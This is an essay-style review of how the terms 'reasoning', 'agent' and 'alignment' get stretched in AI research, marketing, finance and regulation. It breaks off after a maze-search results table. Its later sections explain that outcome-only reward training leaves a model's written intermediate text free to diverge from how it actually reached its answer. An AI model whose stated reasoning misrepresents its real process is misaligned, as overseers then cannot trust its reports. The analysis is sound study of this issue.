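# Terminology inflation in AI research around "reasoning", "agent" and "alignment"

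## What it means for a technical term to be stretched

Terminology inflation happens when people apply a term to weaker cases, or to more cases, while the term keeps the standing of its older, stronger sense. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is prone to it because the field takes much of its vocabulary from words for human abilities, such as learning, memory and understanding. The three words that matter most at present are "reasoning" and "agent", which companies use to describe products they sell, and "alignment", which researchers use for roughly the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Each word has an everyday sense, used by non-specialists, and a narrower technical sense, which a field usually ties to a procedure or a measurement.

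It is normal for a word to have both an ordinary and a technical meaning. Researchers need a name for something new, so they take an existing word that is close enough and define it to suit their purposes. Rehak (2021) points out in *The Language Labyrinth* that "work" in physics is the transfer of energy by a force that moves an object, while in economics it is what people do on purpose to produce goods and services. Similarly, computer scientists call something "transparent" when the user can't see it, while political scientists use the word for something everyone can see. Linguists use the term "polysemy" for one word having several related senses. These can mislead because people carry assumptions from one sense to another. People don't confuse a ball at a palace with the kind that bounces, since those senses are unrelated, but someone who hears that a program "understands" a sentence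 will apply most of what they know about understanding to the program.

Rehak thinks such words do no harm when specialists use them among themselves, and that the damage comes when journalists, publicists and grant applicants bring them back into public debate without their technical definitions. The best-known early critic of AI's vocabulary was less sure that the words were harmless among specialists.

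### Wishful mnemonics

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) complained about the names colleagues gave to parts of their programs, such as UNDERSTAND for a main loop or GOAL for a data structure. Naming code after its purpose is good practice in ordinary programming. Someone who calls a routine SORT knows what sorting is and several ways to do it. Nobody in 1976 knew how to make a program understand English, so a researcher who wrote UNDERSTAND at the top of the loop was assuming what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott called these names wishful mnemonics, a mnemonic being a memorable label for a piece of code.

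A passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recommends that the researcher rename the loop G0034 and then try to "convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding". The researcher could also name the loop for what its code does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. If the researcher's theory is that understanding consists in finding intersections in a network of nodes, that name makes the theory visible to readers, who can then dispute it.

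Renaming works on stored knowledge too. A program of the period might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking a label HAPPINESS to a label STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells what happens when the second label is renamed G1073. The program then holds IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". The program itself hasn't changed, so its apparent knowledge of happiness came from a reader who knows English.

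In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post named after McDermott's essay, Paine (2009) notes that McDermott admitted to all the mistakes the essay ridicules. Mitchell later extended McDermott's idea from programs to tests. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and a high score then makes it sound as if the program has that skill.

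### Suggestive definitions, overloaded terms and suitcase words

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) sorts the misuse of language in machine learning into suggestive definitions, overloaded terminology and suitcase words.

A suggestive definition is a new technical term whose everyday meaning carries connotations that nobody has argued for. Lipton and Steinhardt's examples include the task name "reading comprehension" and the technique names "curiosity" and "fear" (the "fear" paper was one of Lipton's own). This is McDermott's complaint again, with the added difficulty that once such a term has a technical meaning, every later author must either use it and pass the connotation on, or replace it and confuse readers who know the established name.

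A technical term becomes overloaded when authors blur its originally precise meaning, as happened with "deconvolution". A convolution slides a small filter across a signal or an image, and deconvolution, strictly, reverses that operation. The paper that brought the word into deep learning did deal with deconvolution, but later authors used it for any network with "transpose convolutions", layers that turn a small grid of numbers into a larger one without reversing a convolution. Readers who see the word in a new paper now have to work out which meaning is intended.

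The meaning of "generative model" has also been stretched. The term used to mean a model of *p(x)*, the probability distribution of the data, or of *p(x, y)*, the joint distribution of data and labels. A discriminative model, by contrast, gives only *p(y | x)*, the probability of a label given the data. Researchers then began to call anything that produces realistic-looking output a generative model. Lipton and Steinhardt object that this broader use hides a shortcoming of some image generators of the time. These could not infer the probable values of the rest of an input from one part, *p(x₂ | x₁)*, though one might reasonably expect a model of *p(x)* to do so.

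The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used "suitcase word" for a word, such as "consciousness", that packs together many meanings with perhaps no common cause. Lipton and Steinhardt give "interpretability" as an example from machine learning, where two papers that appear to be in dialogue may use the word for different things. "Hallucination" is a more recent case. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rigor in AI* that researchers use it for output that is nonsensical, false, without basis in the input, without basis in the training data, or a mixture of these.

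Lipton and Steinhardt accept suitcase words in some uses, such as "artificial intelligence" as the name of a university department, but object to them in technical arguments. One example is an equation in *Superintelligence* in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats "intelligence" and "optimization power" as though each were a single number.

### Glosslighting

People have been pointing out this confusion since 1976, and LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that it lasts because it is useful. They call ordinary ambiguity innocent polysemy. Strategic polysemy is using a word with several related senses in a way that benefits the speaker, intentionally or not. The form that concerns them in AI is glosslighting (from "glossary" and "gaslight"), which means evoking a word's everyday sense while keeping the technical sense to retreat to when challenged.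 It works only if both senses are reasonably definite, so it differs from the "empty signifier" of political theory, a word whose meaning has become indeterminate.

The use of "introspection" shows how a technical term can be stretched. Researchers claim that language models can introspect, and a title such as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) encourages readers to think of the everyday sense, in which somebody looks inward at their own mind. When a reader objects that nobody has shown that the model has a mind, researchers retreat to the technical sense. On one influential definition, a model introspects when it correctly reports a fact that a stronger model cannot recover, even with access to the first model's training data. This is a claim about prediction, which an experiment can settle without committing anyone to a view about minds.

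Sometimes authors disclaim a term's stronger meaning in advance. LaCroix and colleagues point to a 2025 paper by Ji-An and others, who write that models can "introspect", in quotation marks, and add a footnote disclaiming any implication of consciousness. The footnote may simply be honest, but LaCroix and colleagues argue that people repeat the word without the footnote, so the impression of consciousness remains.

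The paper is less careful to avoid understatement. It ends with a table of plain-language replacements for inflated terms, and the entry for "introspection" states that a model "does not access such states" and only produces text resembling a description of them. The technical definition is meant to test whether a model's reports draw on its internal states, over and above its training data, so a deflating term can beg the question as much as the name UNDERSTAND did.

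### A test for inflation

Lipton and Steinhardt mention, as one consequence of loose language, that authors may conceal a lack of progress by "redefining an unsolved task to refer to something easier". Their remark suggests a way to check any particular word, which is to compare what a system once had to do to be given the name with what it has to do now. The term has inflated if some systems meet the new criterion but fail the old one, and the word still brings them the credit it used to.

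The old criterion for "reading comprehension" was roughly that a reader could answer questions about the meaning of an unfamiliar passage. The new criterion was accurate prediction on a particular dataset. Lipton and Steinhardt recount a 2016 analysis of one such dataset, which consisted of news stories with questions. A system could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and only 2% required more than one; the rest were ambiguous or contained errors. Simpler neural networks and linear classifiers, which do little more than add up weighted clues, beat the elaborate networks that researchers had tried. So researchers can report progress on reading comprehension with a program that matches phrases within one sentence, because it meets the new criterion even though it fails the old one.

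The condition about credit matters. A transpose convolution also meets a new criterion and fails an old one, but calling it "deconvolution" impresses nobody outside the field, so the name does little more than confuse specialists. "AI" is at the other extreme. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that the term picks out no well-defined class of things and has no agreed conditions of use, yet calling something AI still confers prestige on it.

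"AI" is also the term for which the test is weakest. LaCroix and colleagues cite a survey that discusses more than seventy definitions of intelligence, so the old criterion depends on whom one asks. Anyone who applies the test to an everyday word has to choose an old criterion and say which one. It should also be a criterion that people held before the systems appeared. Otherwise a sceptic can make it stricter afterwards to exclude them, just as an enthusiast can loosen it to include them.

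### What does not count as inflation

Ordinary specialisation can look like inflation. Physicists say that gravity does work on a falling rock, but nobody mistakes this for work in the everyday sense. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for deliberately replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that is similar to the original, simple and scientifically fruitful. P. F. Strawson objected that this merely changes the subject. LaCroix and colleagues answer that glosslighting differs from both explication and changing the subject, because the speaker uses the everyday and technical meanings at once. They also warn that even respectable specialisation can go badly when the everyday word is loaded, and cite the social consequences of Darwinian talk about "fitness".

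Metaphor is a harder case, and the best defence of it comes from the word "reward". In the early twentieth century behaviourist psychologists studied how animals learn from rewards. Computer scientists drew on that work for temporal-difference learning, in which a program keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward to expect from each situation and corrects it by the prediction error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

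where *r* is the reward just received, *s* and *s′* are the old and new situations, and γ discounts later rewards. A reward that the program fully expected gives an error of zero. In 1997 the neuroscientists Schultz, Dayan and Montague took the idea back into biology, using this framework to explain the activity of dopamine neurons as a signal of just this kind of error. LaCroix and colleagues accept this as metaphor doing honest scientific work, because the researchers treated it as provisional and confined it to a domain.

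Yet Turner's blog post *Danger of Suggestive Terminology*, which applies McDermott's argument to AI safety research, includes "reward" in a list of words to distrust. Turner argues that the word makes people picture something the trained system finds attractive and will pursue, whereas reward in training is a quantity that adjusts the system and may not be anything the system wants. This objection is compatible with the word's usefulness in dopamine research, where researchers carried over an equation and compared it with the activity of neurons. Someone who concludes that a program wants reward, because reward is the sort of thing one wants, has carried over only the connotation. Whether a metaphor is fruitful therefore depends on what people infer from it and whether they check, so the same word can be useful in one case and misleading in another.

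Finally, a stretched term can become accurate as systems improve. Early programs for "mechanical translation" delivered far less than the name promised, and McDermott joked that a duller label, "word-by-word text manipulation", might have saved their public funding. By 2021 Mitchell, no enthusiast, could list translating sentences between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. The duller label would not have reflected this improvement, since "text manipulation" describes a good translator as well as a bad one.

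The test therefore applies to a particular system at a particular time, and a failure in one year is poor evidence about the next. Later success does not justify the earlier use of a term, because people who called the early programs translators were describing an ability those programs did not have.

### Whether intent matters

Critics of the glosslighting account can fairly say that there is little evidence for its accusation that terms are stretched strategically. LaCroix and colleagues themselves trace "hallucination" to several separate introductions in computing. A 1982 report on text processing used it for cases where the program completely misread a text and gave no sign of the error. From 1985, image processing researchers used it for something useful. These researchers seem to have chosen a vivid word without any plan behind it. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that press coverage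 and investors encourage anthropomorphic language, but they label this speculation and concede that the investors may have come first. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe the attribution of human traits to technology as automatic and unconscious, even in people with technical expertise. McDermott thought a wishful mnemonic most misleads the programmer who chose it, which would be odd if the choice were strategic.

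LaCroix and colleagues first describe strategic polysemy as a case in which the speaker intends to convey distinct senses, but a little later they drop the requirement of intent. Their later version depends on the foreseeable effect of an ambiguous word on a mixed audience and on the incentives that reward its use. They argue that someone who reuses a familiar word instead of coining a new one has made a choice, and that by now everybody knows how the public will understand it. They call carrying on regardless "wilful disregard", and say that neither scare quotes nor footnotes excuse it.

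This mostly succeeds as an argument about responsibility, because people are answerable for harm they could foresee and avoid, whether or not they meant it. It also answers the common defence that these words are only shorthand among experts who know better. Mitchell replies that the shorthand still misleads the public and the press, and can shape how the experts think. The argument is weaker for researchers who arrive after a term is established, because they can't easily avoid the harm. As Lipton and Steinhardt pointed out, using the word spreads its connotation, but dropping it confuses readers. People who coin or promote a term should therefore get more of the blame than those who inherit it.

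By the same test, the reply itself stretches the word "strategic". The old criterion required somebody to have a plan, while the new one requires only that somebody foreseeably benefits. A sincere researcher using the field's standard vocabulary can meet the new criterion without meeting the old one, yet calling that usage strategic still sounds like an accusation of planning. (The echo of "gaslight" also suggests intent, although LaCroix and colleagues cite philosophers who hold that gaslighting needs none.) It seems better to treat whether a term has inflated and who profits from it as separate questions. One can establish inflation by comparing criteria, without knowing anyone's intentions, but showing who profits requires separate evidence about money and careers.

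## Who gains when a label is stretched

Both researchers and developers may have gained from stretching the word "reasoning". In 2022 Google researchers led by Jason Wei found that language models solve more problems if they first write out intermediate steps. The researchers left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but their paper's title says the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". LaCroix and colleagues trace the word from that paper to the technical reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Those reports present the method as a source of better "reasoning capabilities", which in practice means higher scores on standard tests. Developers have since built the method into their products as a "thinking" switch that makes a model write more before it answers.

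Everyone who passes the label along gains something from it. Researchers get a title that people remember, and the company gets a feature that customers feel they understand without an explanation. Journalists get headlines such as "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans", which LaCroix and colleagues quote, though the comparison only works if people and models hallucinate in the same sense. Executives can tell investors that their company belongs to a category investors already want to buy. Later researchers adopt the word from the technical reports because by then it's the keyword their readers know.

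Researchers had this incentive from the beginning. According to LaCroix and colleagues, John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and partly to distinguish the project from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's rival programme.

Anyone can check the route itself by reading the documents. The gains are harder to establish, and both LaCroix and colleagues and the philosopher Aleksandra Przegalińska infer them from incentives. In *AI is a marketing trick*, Przegalińska asserts that the label "AI-powered" attracts investment, justifies higher prices and generates press coverage, but she gives no figures. Gains in share price are the main exception, because economists can compare prices before and after an announcement. Most of the measured evidence is therefore about investors, and about the label "AI" rather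 than "reasoning" or "agent".

### Name changes and share prices

The usual method is an event study. Economists estimate the return a share would normally have earned on a given day, *E(R)*, and subtract it from the actual return *R* to get the abnormal return:

AR = R − E(R).

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns around an announcement. It is the part of the price movement that the announcement might explain.

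Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that took internet-related names during the dot-com boom. The cumulative abnormal return was about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, with no sign of a later decline. The gain was similar whatever the company's involvement with the internet. If investors had been responding to news about the business, the gain would probably have varied with the business.

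The result calls for caution, partly because of the companies involved. In *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, the economist and fund manager Owen Lamont points out that almost all of the 95 traded over the counter, outside the major exchanges, and that strange price movements are common among tiny companies anyway. The label also soon lost its appeal, although Cooper and colleagues had called the increase in value "permanent". Rau and other economists later found that after the crash of mid-2000, investors rewarded companies for taking "dot.com" out of their names.

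A name change usually comes with a new business plan, so a rise in share price could be a reasonable response to the plan. Lamont's best evidence against this explanation comes from companies that changed nothing, where a word in the name is the only plausible cause of the rise. Shares in Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery company based in New Jersey, jumped in January 2026 on news about the territory of Greenland. Shares in several companies with "quantum" in their names but no quantum computers made large gains in late 2024.

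The record for AI is more mixed. Lamont found 33 companies on major US exchanges that had taken AI-themed names since 2023. Lamont knew of no spectacular price rises for most of the companies in a published sample. The exceptions came in April 2026. Myseum, a company with annual revenue of $550, became Myseum.AI and its shares rose 129%. The shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become NewBird AI and sell computing infrastructure, and its shares closed up 582% that day, raising its market value from $22 million to $148 million.

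Allbirds is a poor test of what a word is worth, because much else changed at once. The company had been days from closing for good, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026). *A rose AI by any other name* (Brown, 2026) recounts that it had also sold its shoe business for $39 million and planned to raise another $50 million. The investment bank William Blair, in a note quoted by Axios (2026), blamed the surge in the share price on the small number of shares available to trade, automated buying and "unchecked hype". By the end of April the price had fallen from over $24 to below $10. It surged again in June, when the company changed its name once more, to Smartbird, and appointed a new chief executive, according to Sharecast News' *Allbirds rebrands as Smartbird, appoints new CEO* (2026).

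Farran (2026), in *AI Rebrands*, gives the broadest count of what such companies gained. At least 28 US-listed companies had rebranded or pivoted towards AI since 2023, and at their peaks they were worth a combined $8.7 billion more than in the week before the change, a rise of 106%. Investors who held on have lost over half of that gain, and the market value of seven companies has fallen below its level before the change. The 106% figure makes the gains look larger because it uses each company's highest value after the change, and a volatile share can reach a temporary high without a rebrand. It also doesn't adjust for the rise of the market as a whole. Some companies did change their business, including former cryptocurrency miners. Farran singles out miners such as Cipher Digital, which moved into AI data infrastructure that large cloud companies want to rent.

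### Talk about AI at larger companies

Established companies rarely rename themselves, but they can talk about AI more. Marcin Pietrzak examined filings by companies in the Russell 3000, an index of US shares, from January to May 2023. According to Mirova's *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices*, 59 filings mentioned ChatGPT, and 23 came with a statistically significant abnormal return on the same day or the next. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six, so some filings probably moved prices, though most did not. In *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, Kurter and Bhatti examined 138 announcements by 53 of the largest UK companies between 2019 and 2023 and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero.

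An AI label seems to be worth more when investors have less other information. In *The ChatGPT effect on AI-themed cryptocurrencies*, Ante and Demir found abnormal returns of up to 41% on AI-themed crypto tokens in the two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Nine in ten of the tokens gained, even though ChatGPT was another company's product.

Studies of "AI washing", or overstating a company's use of AI, compare what companies say with what they do. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, describe a 2025 study of US companies in which Li measured talk from company documents and action from the hiring of AI staff. A company's past talk barely predicted its later hiring. Talk still raised share prices around earnings announcements, but over the following 180 trading days only action was associated with higher returns. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency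 Learning* (2026) reports Li's estimate that talk far exceeded action in about 10.8% of company-quarters, and gives 12–15% for two Chinese studies. These percentages depend on the threshold the researchers chose.

Wen and Guo repeated the comparison on Chinese companies from 2018 to 2025. Their measure of talk multiplies the frequency of AI keywords in financial reports by an exaggeration score, which an AI model assigns to the company's investor slides. Their measure of action combines patents, intangible assets and the pay of technical staff. Again talk did not predict action. Companies that exaggerated had unusually high returns three to six months after disclosure and unusually low ones between six and twelve months. Long-term institutional investors, some of whom visit the companies, sold their shares. The exaggeration score is the weak point because it relies on one model's ratings,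 but the pattern matches Li's.

If the pattern holds, shareholders who own the shares before the talk starts and sell before its effect wears off gain at the expense of those who buy from them. Managers also gain if their pay depends on the short-term share price, though Wen and Guo take this point from economic theory and do not test it.

Companies may also use the label defensively. In *AI-washing* (Jones, 2026), two fund managers at Rathbones said that companies were relabelling old technology as AI because investors were looking for likely losers to sell. The only gain for such a company may be that its share price doesn't fall.

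### The estimate of 130 real agent vendors

In June 2025, Gartner, a company that sells technology research and advice, accused many vendors of "agent washing", which it defined as rebranding products such as chatbots and AI assistants "without substantial agentic capabilities" (Gartner, 2025). It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of "agentic AI" vendors were genuine.

Gartner doesn't explain in its press release how it reached this number. It names none of the 130 vendors and gives no threshold for "substantial", which matters because people disagree about what an agent is. The release includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but Gartner asked them how much their organisations had invested, which doesn't show which vendors are genuine. For more information, the release advertises a report for Gartner's clients and the company's conferences.

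Gartner benefits if buyers believe that most vendors are fakes and that telling them apart takes an expert. The claim may still be true, since plenty of vendors probably were relabelling chatbots in mid-2025 and Gartner's analysts talk to more of them than almost anyone. But the number is an expert judgement that Gartner doesn't explain, and it describes the market at that time. Newspapers repeated it anyway. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), a Reuters story, reported the estimate four days later on Gartner's authority.

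Gartner's own use of the word also loosened over the summer. In June it predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. In August Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40% of enterprise applications would include "task-specific agents" by 2026, and explained that adding task specialisation turns an AI assistant into an agent. A vendor that Gartner accused of agent washing in June could reasonably have cited this explanation in its defence. The two forecasts are strictly compatible, since the second concerns a kind of agent that the first may not have counted, but a reader who sees only the headlines will think Gartner now expects agents two years sooner.

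### What customers respond to

Unlike investors, who may buy a label only because they expect others to buy it, customers have to want the product. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite, and all 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would market AI products to knowledgeable customers.

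Seven studies linked lower AI literacy to greater receptivity to AI. Across 27 countries, lower literacy was associated with greater willingness to adopt AI. Students who scored lower on a knowledge test were more willing to use AI for their assignments, and other participants who scored lower reported having used it more over the previous six months. Tully and colleagues attribute this to AI seeming magical. People who don't know how a program can judge whether a joke is funny are more likely to feel awe when it does, and awe makes them want to use it. The researchers advise companies to target less knowledgeable customers and emphasize the magic, and warn that explaining AI may reduce its appeal.

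This advice gives companies an obvious reason to prefer words like "thinking" to "writes intermediate text". But Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge and did not vary the name of a product, so applying their finding to stretched labels is an inference, and two of their other results weaken it. The less knowledgeable participants thought AI less capable, and feared it more, so an exaggerated belief in its abilities can't be what attracted them. The effect also depended on the task. Less knowledgeable participants were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human traits, such as emotions or a sense of humour, but more knowledgeable participants were keener when the researchers described tasks as not needing such traits. Their examples of traits that are not distinctly human include having logic, which is close to "reasoning". On this evidence, the sense of magic might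 help to sell a chatbot as a friend but do little to sell one on its reasoning.

The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) asks where marketers should draw the line between creating excitement and misleading people. Regulators have mostly had to answer that question, but in one well-known case two companies had to agree on what a word meant.

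### A contract that turned on a definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people can do. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Under the companies' earlier agreements, Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. A loose definition therefore favoured OpenAI over Microsoft, because OpenAI could have declared AGI sooner and cut Microsoft off from its most valuable models.

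Over several years, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on ways to decide whether AGI had been reached that did not rely on the word alone. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had privately tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but outsiders would not have guessed that AGI meant this. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

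In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause altogether, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) published, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft has stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

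This is the clearest case of money depending on a definition, and the companies ended up replacing the word with dates and a cap. They say they wanted simplicity and predictability. It probably mattered that each had good lawyers and a reason to resist the other's preferred reading. Someone who buys an "agent" from a software vendor doesn't have those lawyers and usually doesn't know that the meaning is negotiable.

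### Enforcement against false claims

US regulators act on behalf of investors and customers who can't negotiate. In 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions settled Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had made false or misleading claims about their use of AI. They agreed to pay a combined $400,000, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). By comparison, the SEC (2026) obtained $343 million in civil penalties across all its cases in the year to September 2026.

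The Federal Trade Commission has brought similar cases on behalf of consumers. DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the commission also acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was 53% accurate in tests on general-purpose text.

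The newest securities cases involve much larger sums and hardly any AI. In the autumn of 2026 the SEC sued two shell entities that had allegedly impersonated real financial advisers in WhatsApp groups and taken $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reports that the advertised AI trading signals never existed. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) put investors' losses in fake AI trading schemes at more than $15 million. Presumably the fraudsters mentioned AI because they thought it would help, but nobody knows how many victims would have paid without it.

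All these cases rest on a claim that somebody could check, such as whether an adviser used AI or how often a detector makes errors. A fraud case is much harder to bring against a company that sells a chatbot as an "agent", because glosslighting lets the company fall back on a technical sense of the word. The law therefore discourages outright lies about AI more than it discourages stretched words, and may even push careful companies from lying towards stretching words.

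Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* says the agency's lawyers are looking for two kinds of fraud: the use of AI to deceive people on social media, and companies' failure to disclose their use of AI properly. David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, told Reuters in October 2026 that inaccurate statements by AI companies could lead to action, though Reuters named no company under examination. In December 2025 an advisory committee had gone further, recommending that companies issuing securities be required to define "AI". The SEC has not made this a rule, so a company can still use the term in a filing without telling investors what it means.

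## How the meaning of "reasoning" has changed

For most of AI's history, "reasoning" had a stricter meaning than it does now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) defines reasoning as the ability to make inferences, but adds that people who automate it have mostly meant valid deduction, as in mathematics and logic. An inference is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Resolution, a popular rule, derives "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q, or r". A program keeps applying such rules to a list of assumptions until it proves the target statement or runs out of time.

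Early programs of this kind were narrow, but "reasoning" was an accurate word for what they did. Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed in 1956, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. In the 1990s a theorem prover called EQP helped settle an algebra question that the logician Alfred Tarski and many of his students had failed to answer. Mathematicians already knew that proving a certain formula would settle the question, and EQP completed the proof.

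Above all, researchers wanted theorem provers such as EQP to be sound, meaning that their rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The proof a program printed listed the steps it had taken, leaving out dead ends, so nobody needed to ask whether the proof showed how the program had reached its conclusion.

### From worked examples to "reasoning models"

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and until 2022 they were poor at problems with several steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got them to write out intermediate steps by putting eight worked examples before each question. In a worked example, Roger starts with 5 tennis balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11, whereas an ordinary example would give only the answer, 11. This method more than doubled the largest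 models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought looks like a solution and can be interpreted as one, but they chose the name because the text mimics a step-by-step thought process. "Worked-solution prompting" would have described the method just as well without suggesting thought, so "chain of thought" looks like a wishful mnemonic, even though the paper leaves open whether the network reasons.

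"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" presented evidence that the content of the text mattered. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, or wrote the steps after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps. The researchers also read 50 of one model's correct solutions and found sound steps in all but two. Among 50 wrong solutions, just over half had major errors in the steps. Sound steps and correct answers therefore tended to occur together, but this doesn't show that the model reached its answers by the steps it wrote.

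Later that year, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) surveyed the new literature and found no clear definition of reasoning in it. Researchers mostly meant informal reasoning, which relies on intuition and common sense, but often didn't say so. Validity, the core of the older meaning, was no longer required. Huang and Chang added a footnote explaining that their use of "reasoning" did not imply that the models could really reason.

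OpenAI's o1 turned the prompting method into a type of product in 2024. OpenAI trained the model to write intermediate tokens without being asked, and other companies followed with their own "reasoning models" and "thinking" switches. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic charge customers for the raw text but don't show it to them. The text labeled as thinking is usually a summary.

### Three senses of the word

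People now use "reasoning" in at least three senses:

- In the text sense, a model reasons if it writes intermediate tokens before its answer.
- In the problem-solving sense, it reasons if it solves problems that people need inference to solve.
- In the process sense, it reasons if it reaches its answer by the steps that its text describes.

"Reasoning" can mean writing out intermediate steps, solving a problem correctly, or solving it by the steps written out. A theorem prover does all three at once, so its users had no reason to separate these senses. A language model can write ten pages of steps and still get the answer wrong, or solve a problem correctly by a different process from the one its text describes. When a company calls a product a reasoning model, writing out steps is usually enough to justify the label, but the label's prestige comes from the other two senses.

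Researchers call text "faithful" when it accurately reflects what caused the answer, and the process sense of "reasoning" requires this. Faithful text can still contain invalid steps, as when a student makes a mistake in their working and writes it down. If a student copies the answer and then invents a flawless derivation, the derivation is valid but unfaithful.

### Why checked answers leave the text free

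The usual way to train a reasoning model explains how these senses come apart. Given a problem *x*, the model writes intermediate text *z* and then an answer *y*. An ordinary program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number or running some code. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase the expected reward

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)].

The reward doesn't depend on the text *z*. If a sequence ends in a correct answer, training makes the whole sequence more likely, including any mistakes or irrelevant remarks. This should produce models that write a lot of text and solve more problems. It would produce faithful text only if faithfulness happened to help the model answer correctly.

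Such training may make the intermediate text somewhat more faithful, but there is no guarantee. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) that the chances of this were "not very high". DeepSeek's experience also suggests that the text that works best for a model may be hard for people to read. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and it mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate text. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek then retrained it on carefully selected English text, which made its intermediate text easier to read but its answers less accurate.

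The length of a model's text is no more reliable as a sign of reasoning. DeepSeek took the growing length of its model's text as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues respond that DeepSeek's method divides the final reward equally among the tokens, which favours longer text whether or not it helps. Some cognitive scientists compare the length of a model's text with the time people spend on a problem, but *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that longer text may only reflect style or how the model follows instructions.

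### Models trained on the wrong working

One can't easily check whether DeepSeek R1's text is valid, because it runs for pages in ordinary language. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small models from scratch on a task where a program could check every step. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. For the working, they used the record of a standard search algorithm called A*, which always explores next the cell *n* with the lowest value of

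f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where *g* is the distance travelled so far and *h* an estimate of the distance left. The record lists each cell as A* adds it to the search or finishes with it. A checker can replay the record and reject it at the first illegal step.

The researchers trained some models on 500,000 mazes, each with its correct record and path. They trained others on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the record for a different one. They trained a third group on the paths without any records. They then tested the models on several kinds of maze, including kinds absent from their training. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which each model found a legal path.

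| Training data | Tested on loop-free mazes | Tested on scattered walls | Tested on caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Loop-free mazes, correct working | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free mazes, swapped working | 83.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Scattered walls, correct working | 40.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Scattered walls, swapped working | 45.8 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

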